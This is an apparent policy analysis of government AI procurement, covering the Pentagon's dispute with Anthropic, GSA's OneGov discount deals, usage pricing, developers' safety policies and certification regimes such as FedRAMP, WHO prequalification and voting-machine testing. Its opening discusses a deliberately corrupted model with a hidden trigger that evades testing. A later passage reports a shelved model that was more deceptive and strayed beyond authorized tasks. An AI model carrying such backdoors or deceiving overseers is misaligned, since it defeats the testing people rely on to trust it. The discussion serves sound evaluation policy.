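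By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of its model before delivering it. Tests only partly protect against this. Suppose a corrupted model misbehaves on one realistic prompt in 10,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time. A competent saboteur could make the fault even harder to detect by choosing a trigger that no tester would think to try.

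However, the same is true of any company that delivers a frontier model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other black-box models. That left only its distrust of Anthropic, which is a weak basis for suspecting sabotage, because a company that planned to corrupt its model in secret would have little reason to argue openly for limits in the contract. The government's conduct also suggested that it was not very worried. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use it.

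Katsas's point about built-in restrictions is stronger, because a refusal trained into a model doesn't depend on the developer having remote control. The copy on a military server will refuse the same requests during a battle as it did when it was delivered. But acceptance tests are well suited to finding such refusals. If the Pentagon tries the tasks it cares about and Claude refuses 40 out of 2,000, the Pentagon learns of the problem before deployment. It can then ask Anthropic for a version that does those tasks, or buy from someone else. The evidence about refusals therefore supports thorough testing at least as well as it supports exclusion. No test covers every order a commander might give in a war, but that limitation applies to every supplier's model.

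### Rivals that accepted the Pentagon's terms

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon by late February, and Google was close to one, according to New York Times reporting cited by Common Dreams.

All three companies were negotiating under Hegseth's January order, so any contract they signed after it should contain the "any lawful use" term. The term is in effect an eligibility requirement, because a bidder that rejects it is excluded however well its model performs, just as Supplier T was excluded when it could not meet a 60-day deadline. Nothing in Lin's ruling suggests that rivals won this work because their models did better in tests. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities in the same meeting in which he threatened to exclude Anthropic.

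OpenAI appears to have kept at least one safeguard. In an internal memo later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight. Lin's ruling does not describe what the layer does or who can change it.

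The safeguard's value depends on those details. A filter that blocks certain requests could restrain the military more than Anthropic's terms did, because Anthropic had no way to enforce them. If the Pentagon can switch the filter off, it restrains very little. An effective filter also creates a legal risk for its maker. Katsas counted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence against Anthropic, and the same reasoning could apply to any rival whose product blocks a military task, if the Pentagon became dissatisfied with that company.

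### What other suppliers can infer

The damage went well beyond one contract, as a supplier watching the case would notice. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. How much such losses matter depends on the share of a developer's revenue that comes from government work.

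In court, the Justice Department tried to narrow the effect of the first designation. It said military contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Many contractors may prefer not to rely on these distinctions. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

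A company that insists on testing also has some reason to worry, but its position differs from Anthropic's because a testing condition ends when the results are in and need not restrict what the military does afterwards. The risk depends largely on when the tests take place. If a supplier asks for 90 days of trials before delivery, the Pentagon knows when it can start relying on the product. If the supplier instead requires a new trial before each new kind of mission, a commander may have to wait for the supplier's approval during a crisis, which looks much like the veto Hegseth complained about. A cautious supplier should therefore put its tests in the delivery schedule and agree in advance on what counts as a pass.

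Anthropic's earlier experience is more encouraging for suppliers that set conditions. Its two limits were in place for about two years, and in that time the Pentagon gave it security clearance and a large agreement. The department found the limits unacceptable only after it adopted a policy against them. A condition that one set of officials accepts can therefore become grounds for exclusion under a later policy, even if the supplier and its product stay the same.

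The case can't show how the government would treat a supplier that insisted only on testing, because Anthropic did not do that. It also combined a refused contract term, a public argument, a hostile president and an active military conflict. Lin concluded that the public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the government maintained that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. If Lin is right, a company that quietly declines a term may lose only the contract. Some suppliers may already have negotiated limits or tests in private and kept their contracts, which would attract no lawsuits and little news coverage.

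## Price, speed and private customers

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over contract terms, civilian agencies could buy the leading developers' models for a dollar or less. GSA negotiated these offers under OneGov, a program it launched in April 2025 to buy common products for the whole government as a single customer. Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, described the aim as using "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point" in Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. The offers made AI available to millions of staff within months, but they also gave agencies much less reason to compare suppliers before buying.

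### What each developer charged

OpenAI moved first, in August 2025, by offering any federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, for $1 (GSA, 2025). The same product had cost $191 per user per year on GSA's Schedule, a spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, an agency with 50,000 users would have paid $9.55 million a year. Anthropic matched the $1 price within a week and opened its offer to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). Later entrants charged even less, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

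| Developer | Introductory offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50 percent off usage prices, October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for a year, later extended to the end of October 2026 | 40 percent off usage prices |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | No successor announced by late October 2026 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Offer runs to March 2027 |
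| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Offer runs to April 2027 |
| Microsoft | Copilot free for the first year | Part of a longer package of discounts |

Official descriptions of the price differ. The August 2025 announcement says OpenAI will charge $1 per agency, but *OneGov IT*, GSA's catalog of offers, lists ChatGPT at $1 per user. The agency with 50,000 users would pay $1 under the first description and $50,000 under the second. Both amounts are tiny compared with the old price, but the difference matters for the rules on competition.

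GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion across roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, more than twice the old annual price of ChatGPT Enterprise. Some employees may have had several products, and GSA's announcement does not include the calculation. A discount also saves an agency money only on things it would otherwise have bought, and agencies seem unlikely to have paid full price to let 3.5 million people try a chatbot. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, told FedScoop that a deal is good only if the buyer needs the product and would have been willing to pay more.

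### Buying without comparing

Agencies that order through OneGov must still obtain quotes and document their choice, according to GSA's catalog. At $1 per agency, this requirement has little effect, because the ordering rules GSA refers to have generally let agencies place very small orders with any suitable vendor on the Schedule without asking others. The limit for such orders rose to $15,000 in October 2025. If the price was instead $1 per user, the agency with 50,000 users would have exceeded the limit and had to look at other vendors' offers, but it could have done so by comparing catalogs, without testing anything.

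GSA also did not hold a competition to decide which products to offer at these prices. It added ChatGPT and Claude to the government-wide list by modifying a contract that the reseller Carahsoft already held, although GSA's catalog describes the agreements as the result of competitive processes. Ask Sage, a rival seller of AI to the government, protested to GAO. According to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025), the company's complaints included unmet security requirements, avoided competition and potential vendor lock-in.

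GAO dismissed the protest over ChatGPT in December 2025 without deciding whether any of this was true. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) classed the change as contract administration, which GAO does not review, and GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) reached the same result for Claude. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that GAO also did not regard Ask Sage as an interested party, because the company had not bid for the contract itself. So a competitor that thinks a nominal price has let a rival avoid a proper comparison may be unable to get GAO to consider the complaint.

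GSA did open the program to rivals. Six large suppliers had offers in it, and GSA publicly invited more. But a small company that pays a developer for access to a model can hardly sell the result for 47 cents. The offers favored companies that could afford to give their product away, regardless of how good their tests were.

Scoring rules based on price ratios also give absurd results when prices are nominal. Suppose Supplier T, the company that tests, charges an agency $1, and Supplier U charges 42 cents. With 60 points for price and 40 for quality, U gets all 60 price points and T gets 25.2. T would need a lead of 87 points on a 100-point quality scale to offset the 58-cent difference. An agency can avoid this by scoring the expected cost over several years, including integration, training and the price after the promotion ends. That requires the supplier to commit to a later price, which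 most of the introductory offers did not do.

However, the same low prices made a good comparison unusually affordable. At the per-agency prices, an agency could have licensed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for $3.14 in total and given all five the same 300 tasks. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA had launched the deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". That is sensible, but a year of general use is a controlled test only if someone chooses the tasks, records the results and compares them with a rival's. Otherwise, the agency mainly learns whether its staff like the product.

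### What happened when the offers ended

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that the developers wanted him to build his organization's workflows around their products. He said that when the price later went from a dollar a year "to being a million dollars a minute", it would take too much time and effort to stop using them.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expects habit, more than technology, to make it hard for agencies to switch AI products. Competing chatbots do similar things, so replacing one is fairly easy in theory, but staff accumulate saved projects, instructions and ways of working. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she argues that switching involves "unwinding months of institutional dependency". By May 2026, more than 120 orders had made AI available to about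 3.4 million people. Tillipman advised agencies to secure their terms before renewal, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive" renewal. The renewal terms Carahsoft had published were vague. Google's customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and OpenAI's would pay based on their number of users.

A case at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) soon tested this argument. HHS had rolled out Claude to its workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, it announced that it would give Anthropic a limited contract without competition. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence and pointed out that these are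 fairly general chatbot services.

Her reading is persuasive. HHS had been the first agency to take up OpenAI's $1 offer, so it had some experience of a competing product. Its notice gave "continuity of the existing Claude deployment" as the requirement, which no competitor could meet however well its model performed. HHS may still have had a practical reason, because withdrawing a tool from its whole workforce for several months could cost more than a short extension. The agency says it will hold a competition for a longer contract with several suppliers.

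The Food and Drug Administration, another part of the same department, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini early in 2026, which shows that agencies can switch. But it did so because the president had banned Anthropic, so the example is little evidence of whether an agency would switch over price or a poor test result.

### Paying for use

OpenAI's new agreement with GSA, announced on 10 September 2026, replaced the flat $1 price with a charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agencies pay half the normal rate for 27 months from 1 October, with no minimum order. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly fee per user, and that the deal extends to state, local and tribal governments, covering about 23 million people. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic,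 touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic followed on 27 October with 40 percent off and no minimum. GSA began charging for its USAi platform in September. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of use, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

Agencies can no longer be sure what they will spend. Wilkinson cites analysts at Gartner and Forrester who warn that token charges are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for most of the bill. For example, if tokens cost an agency $5 per million after the discount, 980 employees who each use 2 million tokens a month would cost it $9,800 a month. Another 20 running automated agents that use 500 million tokens each per month would add $50,000, more than 80 percent of the total.

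The change is mostly good for testing. Under a flat price of a dollar, an agency had no financial reason to find out which model did a job more efficiently. Now it does, because neither the discount nor the price per token shows what a task will cost. A model at $5 per million tokens that needs 20,000 tokens to finish a task costs 10 cents per task, while a model at $4 that needs 40,000 costs 16 cents. The agency can learn this only by running its own tasks on both. The tokens for such a test cost little, since 2,000 attempts at 20,000 tokens each would cost $200 on the first model. The main expense is still the staff time needed to judge the answers.

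Without minimum orders, an agency can also move its spending from one developer to another mid-contract. That restores some of the leverage Tillipman thought agencies would lose, provided staff know how to use more than one product.

### How much the government's money matters

The four Pentagon agreements of July 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million, a figure Judge Lin's ruling confirms for Anthropic. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) cites a securities filing that puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, up more than $5 billion from the previous quarter. Over the agreement's two years, the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic at most an average of $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 percent of that revenue. The one-quarter increase in revenue was more than 25 times the ceiling for the whole agreement.

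Chatbot sales to civilian agencies would add little to a large developer's revenue. If a single developer sold licenses for all 3.5 million employees in GSA's figure at the old price of $191, it would receive about $670 million a year, or 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Spending on automated agents could eventually be much larger, because an agent can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a person asking questions.

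A developer would notice losing 1 percent of its revenue but would be unlikely to redesign its testing to avoid the loss. If a model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, a new test that delayed all sales of that model by a week would defer about $130 million. A requirement limited to the version sold to the government would cost far less and be more likely to be accepted.

The government also influences developers through its contractors. A developer might earn 1 percent of its revenue from agencies and 15 percent from companies that also hold federal contracts. If a fifth of those companies' use of the model is for government work, a rule covering that work affects another 3 percent of the developer's revenue. The effect could be larger, because many companies would rather use one model throughout than keep separate tools for public and private customers. The supply-chain designation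 of Anthropic alarmed business customers partly for this reason. A testing requirement could also influence developers through contractors, with much less damage, because a contractor that wants a single model would have a reason to choose one that had passed.

Developers seem to have wanted something other than money from OneGov, since they competed to offer the lowest price when the difference was worth a few cents per agency. They presumably valued millions of new users, later sales and a good relationship with the administration. GSA could have asked for more in return, such as advance copies of new models for testing or the results of tests on government tasks. The OpenAI deal includes GSA's AI terms and conditions, but GSA's announcements present the discount as the main achievement.

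### Tests in a fast market

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that rapid progress can make lengthy trials pointless. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026), he promotes USAi as a way to skip months of approvals and let GSA handle the "boring" work of buying and testing. The pace of releases supports his argument. According to the testing company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). An agency that took the full 30 days allowed under GSA's clause to evaluate one of these models could expect two more before it finished.

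But most of the work in a good trial goes into choosing realistic tasks and deciding what counts as a correct answer, and an agency can reuse both with the next model, so the second trial may take only days. Central testing by GSA would save even more time, though it cannot show how a model handles a particular agency's records. Horton similarly complained that OneGov contracts were too general for agencies that need different things from the same product.

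Developers face the same pressure before release, and OpenAI recently resisted it by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

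The decision left OpenAI without its planned model while Google was releasing several. On 28 October Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, although only selected users could get it. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it ranked above Gemini 4 Neon. By that measure, the decision set OpenAI back a few weeks, but the company stayed among the leaders. It may also have lost sales, which the ranking does not measure. Its federal deal is no evidence either way, because OpenAI signed it before news of the shelving and agencies had not committed to spend anything.

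OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax required safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic went further when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It dropped a promise to stop training more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, and made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its rivals.

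The case for such provisions is that a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making the world safer. However, they make each company's caution depend on the least careful serious competitor. Both policies deal more with how a developer responds to a danger than with whether it looks for one, so testing can continue after the safeguards weaken. But a test matters less to customers if a bad result no longer delays the product. A large buyer could hold every supplier to the same minimum, which would give a careful developer less reason to use its exception.

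### Why developers hesitate to agree on tests

Developers could also set a common minimum themselves, but antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

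The suit's claim is still only an allegation, and several executives publicly favoring the same policy is not the same as a deal between their companies. Still, the suit shows the risk in a joint testing rule. If four developers agreed to test every new model for 60 days before selling it, customers could complain that the companies had agreed to delay better products. An agreement to share test methods, with each company choosing its own release date, should be easier to defend. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to work on common standards, so they may soon have to find out which kinds of cooperation the law allows.

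In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Procurement avoids much of the antitrust problem because, when an agency writes a test into a solicitation, each developer can decide alone whether to meet it, without promising anything to competitors. A supplier that decides on its own to insist on testing is also fairly safe legally, but it bears the commercial cost that an agreement would have spread among competitors.

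### What private customers pay for

Private customers provide most of the money, so their demands may shape testing more than any federal memo. Those demands tend to concern the customer's own work. For example, a company that follows Zava's advice on comparing models will reward a developer whose product does its tasks well at a low price. The company has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger design a pathogen, because that test would mostly benefit other people.

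Insurers could change this by charging less for tested products, and a few have started to. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. Much of the industry has been more cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let general liability policies exclude harm from generative AI. These exclusions apply however well a model has been tested, so they give customers no direct reason to prefer a well-tested one. They may still encourage testing, because a company without insurance has to pay for the harm itself.

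Direct evidence on whether private customers pay more for a tested model is hard to find. Anthropic has made safety part of its public identity, and its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. This shows that a reputation for caution is compatible with very fast growth, but a simpler explanation for the growth is that its models were also among the most capable on the market. A fair comparison would need two products of similar ability and price, only one of which came with good test results. The Department of Veterans Affairs' scribe competition is better evidence because doing well in it led directly to paid pilots, but the buyer was a government agency and had promised that reward in advance.

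The popularity of Chinese open-weight models suggests the opposite. A report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. These customers may have tested the models thoroughly for their own purposes. But demand for Chinese models in general continued to grow despite an unfavorable evaluation of one DeepSeek model by CAISI, a government evaluator, though some customers may have chosen other models or fixed the weaknesses.

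The two chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would use the government's influence over its contractors. But it would select models by country of origin regardless of their test results, as GSA's rules on foreign control do.

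## Certificates required before a sale

A ban by country of origin keeps out good products along with bad ones. A buyer that wants to select on quality can instead require every product to pass a set test and receive a certificate before it can be sold. But if the certificate costs every applicant the same amount, it burdens a small company much more than a large one, and may leave the buyer with only a few big suppliers. Public buyers of cloud services, medicines and voting machines have relied on certificates for years, with very different results.

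### Cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, has vetted the security of cloud services for US agencies since 2011. Its principle is "do once, use many times", so other agencies can rely on the first review. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route before the recent reform. A company found an agency willing to sponsor it, wrote a security plan, hired an approved assessor to test the service, and drew up a schedule for fixing the weaknesses the assessor found. The agency reviewed the file and decided whether to authorize the service. FedRAMP staff then checked the assessor's reports and could ask for more repairs before listing the service as authorized.

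Eight of the 13 companies that GAO questioned estimated that certification had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. These estimates are hard to compare because one company's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered labor and infrastructure changes. A company that expects to earn $1 million a year from agencies would need three years to recover $3 million, while one that expects $100 million would need 11 days. Sponsoring agencies mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, which helps explain why companies had trouble finding sponsors.

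Better figures are unlikely to appear soon. FedRAMP proposed in January 2026 that companies report what their assessments cost, but dropped the idea a month later. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), some commenters had warned that companies might falsify the numbers.

The delays were as serious as the costs. FedRAMP (2025) said the program had been in crisis in the fall of 2024, when final approval was taking more than a year and a newcomer could expect the whole process to last two to three years. Just over 350 services had completed it in 13 years. FedRAMP also concluded that its requirements had pushed companies into building separate government versions of their products, which were less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones. The requirements may still have made these versions more secure.

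Some companies sold to agencies without a certificate. In late 2022, nine agencies reported using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized. In an earlier GAO survey, 15 of 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP, and one of them was using 90 unauthorized services. Counting only authorized services therefore misses some companies that had government customers.

Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data, shows how hard it is to refuse a certificate once agencies depend on a product. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of the product from internal records and interviews. The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it, and FedRAMP's reviewers received the file that April. They asked for diagrams showing how Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of work,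 the reviewers still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

A new team reopened the review in 2024, but it got through only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product that December, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for how such diagrams should look.

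### What the FedRAMP reform changed

FedRAMP announced a new route called 20x in March 2025. It relies heavily on automated checks of a service's security, and according to LexBlog, companies that use it do not need a sponsor. FedRAMP approvals rose from 49 in fiscal year 2024, by FedScoop's count, to 144 in fiscal 2025. Of those 144, 131 came under the old rules and 13 under the new ones.

Most of that increase can't have come through the new route. Nearly 90 services were waiting when fiscal 2025 began, and FedRAMP moved almost all its staff onto the backlog. If it approved all of them that year, the old route produced only about 40 other approvals, fewer than the year before. Growth has also slowed since then. The year's 144 approvals, added to the earlier 350, bring the total to about 495 services at the end of September 2025. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* counted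 502 in the first half of 2026. FedRAMP's list had 557 in late November, 37 of which had come through 20x. That is a net gain of about 60 in 14 months, although new approvals may have been higher if some services left the list.

FedRAMP's board also told reviewers to make sure that agencies had the information they needed to judge risks, rather than try to eliminate all risk as they had before. GSA told ProPublica that it is not FedRAMP's job to decide whether a service is secure enough. ProPublica also found that the program had about two dozen employees left and its smallest budget in a decade. Former staff described it as little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says it now has stronger oversight. Faster approvals could therefore reflect better methods, an easier test or both. Comparing security failures among services approved before and after the change would help show which, but would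 require several years of data.

### How AI products got priority

FedRAMP has moved AI products to the front of the queue twice. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) announced the first scheme, which covered generative AI and relied on developers' model cards instead of benchmark scores. The Trump administration ended it in January 2025, according to a FedRAMP timeline (2026).

The second scheme, for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely, began that August. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. A product had to have business features such as single sign-on, keep each customer's data separate, and be available on GSA's Schedule. Its maker had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. None of the criteria concerned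 whether the chatbot's answers were accurate or safe.

The demand criterion favored companies that agencies already knew. It also favored developers that could afford to sell at a loss, since five agencies are more likely to want a product that costs a dollar. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product to get priority, in September 2025. Perplexity's was the second, according to a November article, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025). Both companies had OneGov deals. Priority also made products eligible for a pilot that was closed to most newcomers. The pilot was for FedRAMP's Moderate level, which covers most of the authorizations agencies use, and it was limited to companies that had passed the first pilot, prioritized AI products and a few kinds of security tool (FedRAMP, 2026).

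OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorization on 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after ChatGPT joined the priority list. The authorization covered the company's most powerful models at the time, including GPT-5.5. But the government version still lacked some features. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the certified version of ChatGPT supports only its basic chat mode.

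Developers could also reach agencies through a cloud company that already had a certificate. FedScoop reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had its own FedRAMP authorization when they made their $1 offers. But Claude and Meta's Llama models had received approval at the High level inside Amazon's government cloud, according to AWS's *Accelerating government innovation*. This helped the developers enter the market quickly. It also strengthened Amazon's position, because a developer without a certificate needs a partner that has one.

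Approving an update used to take as long as approving a product the first time. A software trade group complained in 2023 that FedRAMP often took 4 to 12 months to approve a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) let companies notify agencies instead of asking first. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules, which become binding on existing certificate holders in 2027.

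| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses agency data in a new way | At least 30 business days before starting, with final plans at least 10 business days before |

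Ten business days is usually two weeks, and Google has recently released a model about every 12 days, so an agency might hear about one model only after the next had come out. This is reasonable for data security, because a new model on the same servers may handle data exactly as the old one did. But the new model's answers could be very different, and FedRAMP does not require anyone to compare them with the old model's.

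### Medicines and vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) checks medicines and vaccines on behalf of buyers that cannot easily do it themselves. Its prequalification program began with vaccines in 1987 and added medicines in 2001, starting with drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. UNICEF and other UN agencies rely on it, as does the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of those three diseases in poorer countries.

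WHO publishes a list of the products it wants to assess and the evidence it needs. Manufacturers then submit a file for each product. For a generic drug, the file generally includes a bioequivalence study, which shows that the body absorbs the copy in the same way as the original. Experts, many from national regulators, review the file, while inspectors visit the factory and may visit the laboratory that ran the study. The process commonly takes a year or two, including the time the manufacturer needs to answer questions. WHO assessed medicines for free at first and later introduced fees, but for many companies, bringing a factory up to standard costs more.

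A demanding certificate evidently does not have to close a market, since Indian generic makers entered this one. *A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010) analyzed 17,646 donor-funded purchases of HIV drugs by 115 countries between 2003 and 2008. Over that period, the number of Indian companies supplying these drugs rose from four to 10, and the number of their products from 14 to 53. By the end, they supplied more than 80 percent of the annual volume.

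The fall in prices began before WHO published its first list of prequalified HIV drugs in 2002. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug HIV treatment for $350 per patient per year, when the usual price in rich countries was more than $10,000. Indian companies could also copy drugs that were under patent elsewhere, because Indian law did not allow patents on medicines themselves until 2005. The Global Fund and the US government began spending billions of dollars on treatment in the same years. Prequalification probably mattered because it let cautious donors spend that money on generics. The purchase data can't show how much smaller the Indian companies' sales would have been without it.

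Vaccines followed a similar pattern. Until 2006, UNICEF had one supplier of the vaccine that protects children against five diseases. In 2016 it signed contracts with six, at an average of 84 cents a dose, down from about $3.50 in the early 2000s. Here too, there were other causes. Gavi, an international fund for vaccines, paid for large, predictable orders, which gave manufacturers a reason to build factories and apply for the certificate.

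Chinese vaccine makers were shut out for much longer, and an individual company could do little about it. WHO accepts a vaccine only if the regulator in the producing country meets WHO's standards. China's regulator first met them in 2011, so before then even an excellent Chinese factory could not have sold to UNICEF. The first Chinese vaccine qualified in 2013. FedRAMP's old sponsorship rule had a similar effect, because a company with a secure product could fail if no agency would sponsor it.

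WHO tested the quality of malaria medicines on sale in six African countries and reported the results in 2011. Of the samples it tested fully, 28.5 percent failed, but fewer than 4 percent of the prequalified ones did. Much of this gap may exist because companies with good factories are more likely to seek the certificate. A 2004 case involving HIV drugs is better evidence that the checks themselves improve quality. WHO inspectors found problems with studies that outside laboratories had run for two Indian companies, Cipla and Ranbaxy. WHO removed several of the companies' drugs from its list and restored them only after the companies had produced new evidence.

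### Voting machines

American voting machines have a federal certificate, and few companies supply them. *The Business of Voting* (University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, 2017) found that three companies served 92 percent of eligible voters. Election Systems & Software (ES&S) had 44 percent, Dominion 37 percent and Hart InterCivic 11 percent. Dominion changed owners in 2025 and is now called Liberty Vote.

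A manufacturer that wants the certificate applies to the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency Congress created in 2002. It pays an accredited laboratory to test its voting system against published guidelines, and the commission then decides whether to certify the system. Federal law doesn't require the certificate, but many states require it or some part of the process, and often add their own checks. Estimates of the cost run from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million for a new system.

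The process has been slow. The commission opened its program in 2007 and certified its first system in 2009. It adopted new guidelines in February 2021, but did not certify a system under them until 2025.

The Wharton study counts certification among the barriers to entry. It put the industry's revenue at about $300 million a year. A newcomer with 1 percent of that would take in $3 million, so a $2 million certificate would use up two-thirds of its annual revenue, compared with about 1.5 percent for a company with ES&S's share.

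But other causes explain much of the concentration. Congress gave states more than $3 billion after the disputed election of 2000, and they replaced their machines within a few years. Few sales followed, because a county that has just bought machines may not need new ones for a decade or more. In 2009 ES&S bought the voting business of its rival Diebold, which gave it more than 70 percent of the market, according to the Justice Department. The department made ES&S sell some of what it had bought. Dominion bought those assets and soon took over Sequoia, another large competitor. Four big suppliers had become three in under a year, and none of these deals had much to do with the federal certificate. ES&S and Diebold were already the largest suppliers before the commission certified anything, though a less formal national testing scheme existed then.

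Places that use voting systems without the federal certificate offer a rough comparison. VotingWorks, a nonprofit newcomer, found early customers in Mississippi, which does not require the certificate. Los Angeles County developed its own system and had California certify it. Both cases suggest that the federal requirement keeps some alternatives out. But if it were the main obstacle, more newcomers would probably have won large shares of the market in states without it, and VotingWorks has remained small. Certification probably helps the big three keep their position more than it helped them gain it.

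People can also easily credit the certificate with improvements that had other causes. The share of ballots that recorded no vote for president fell from about 1.9 percent in 2000 to 1.1 percent in 2004, before the commission's certification program existed, partly because states had retired their punch-card machines. The earlier national tests had checked whether voting machines met a specification. In 2007, researchers working for California tried to break into machines that had passed those tests and found serious security flaws.

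### Keeping a certified market open

Companies can prepare for a test only if they know what it requires. WHO states in advance what evidence a file must contain, while Microsoft and FedRAMP argued for years over how detailed a diagram had to be. But clear criteria alone do not prevent concentration, since the voting guidelines are public and very detailed and the market for voting systems is still concentrated. For AI models, an agency should publish what a test measures and the score needed to pass, but keep the questions secret.

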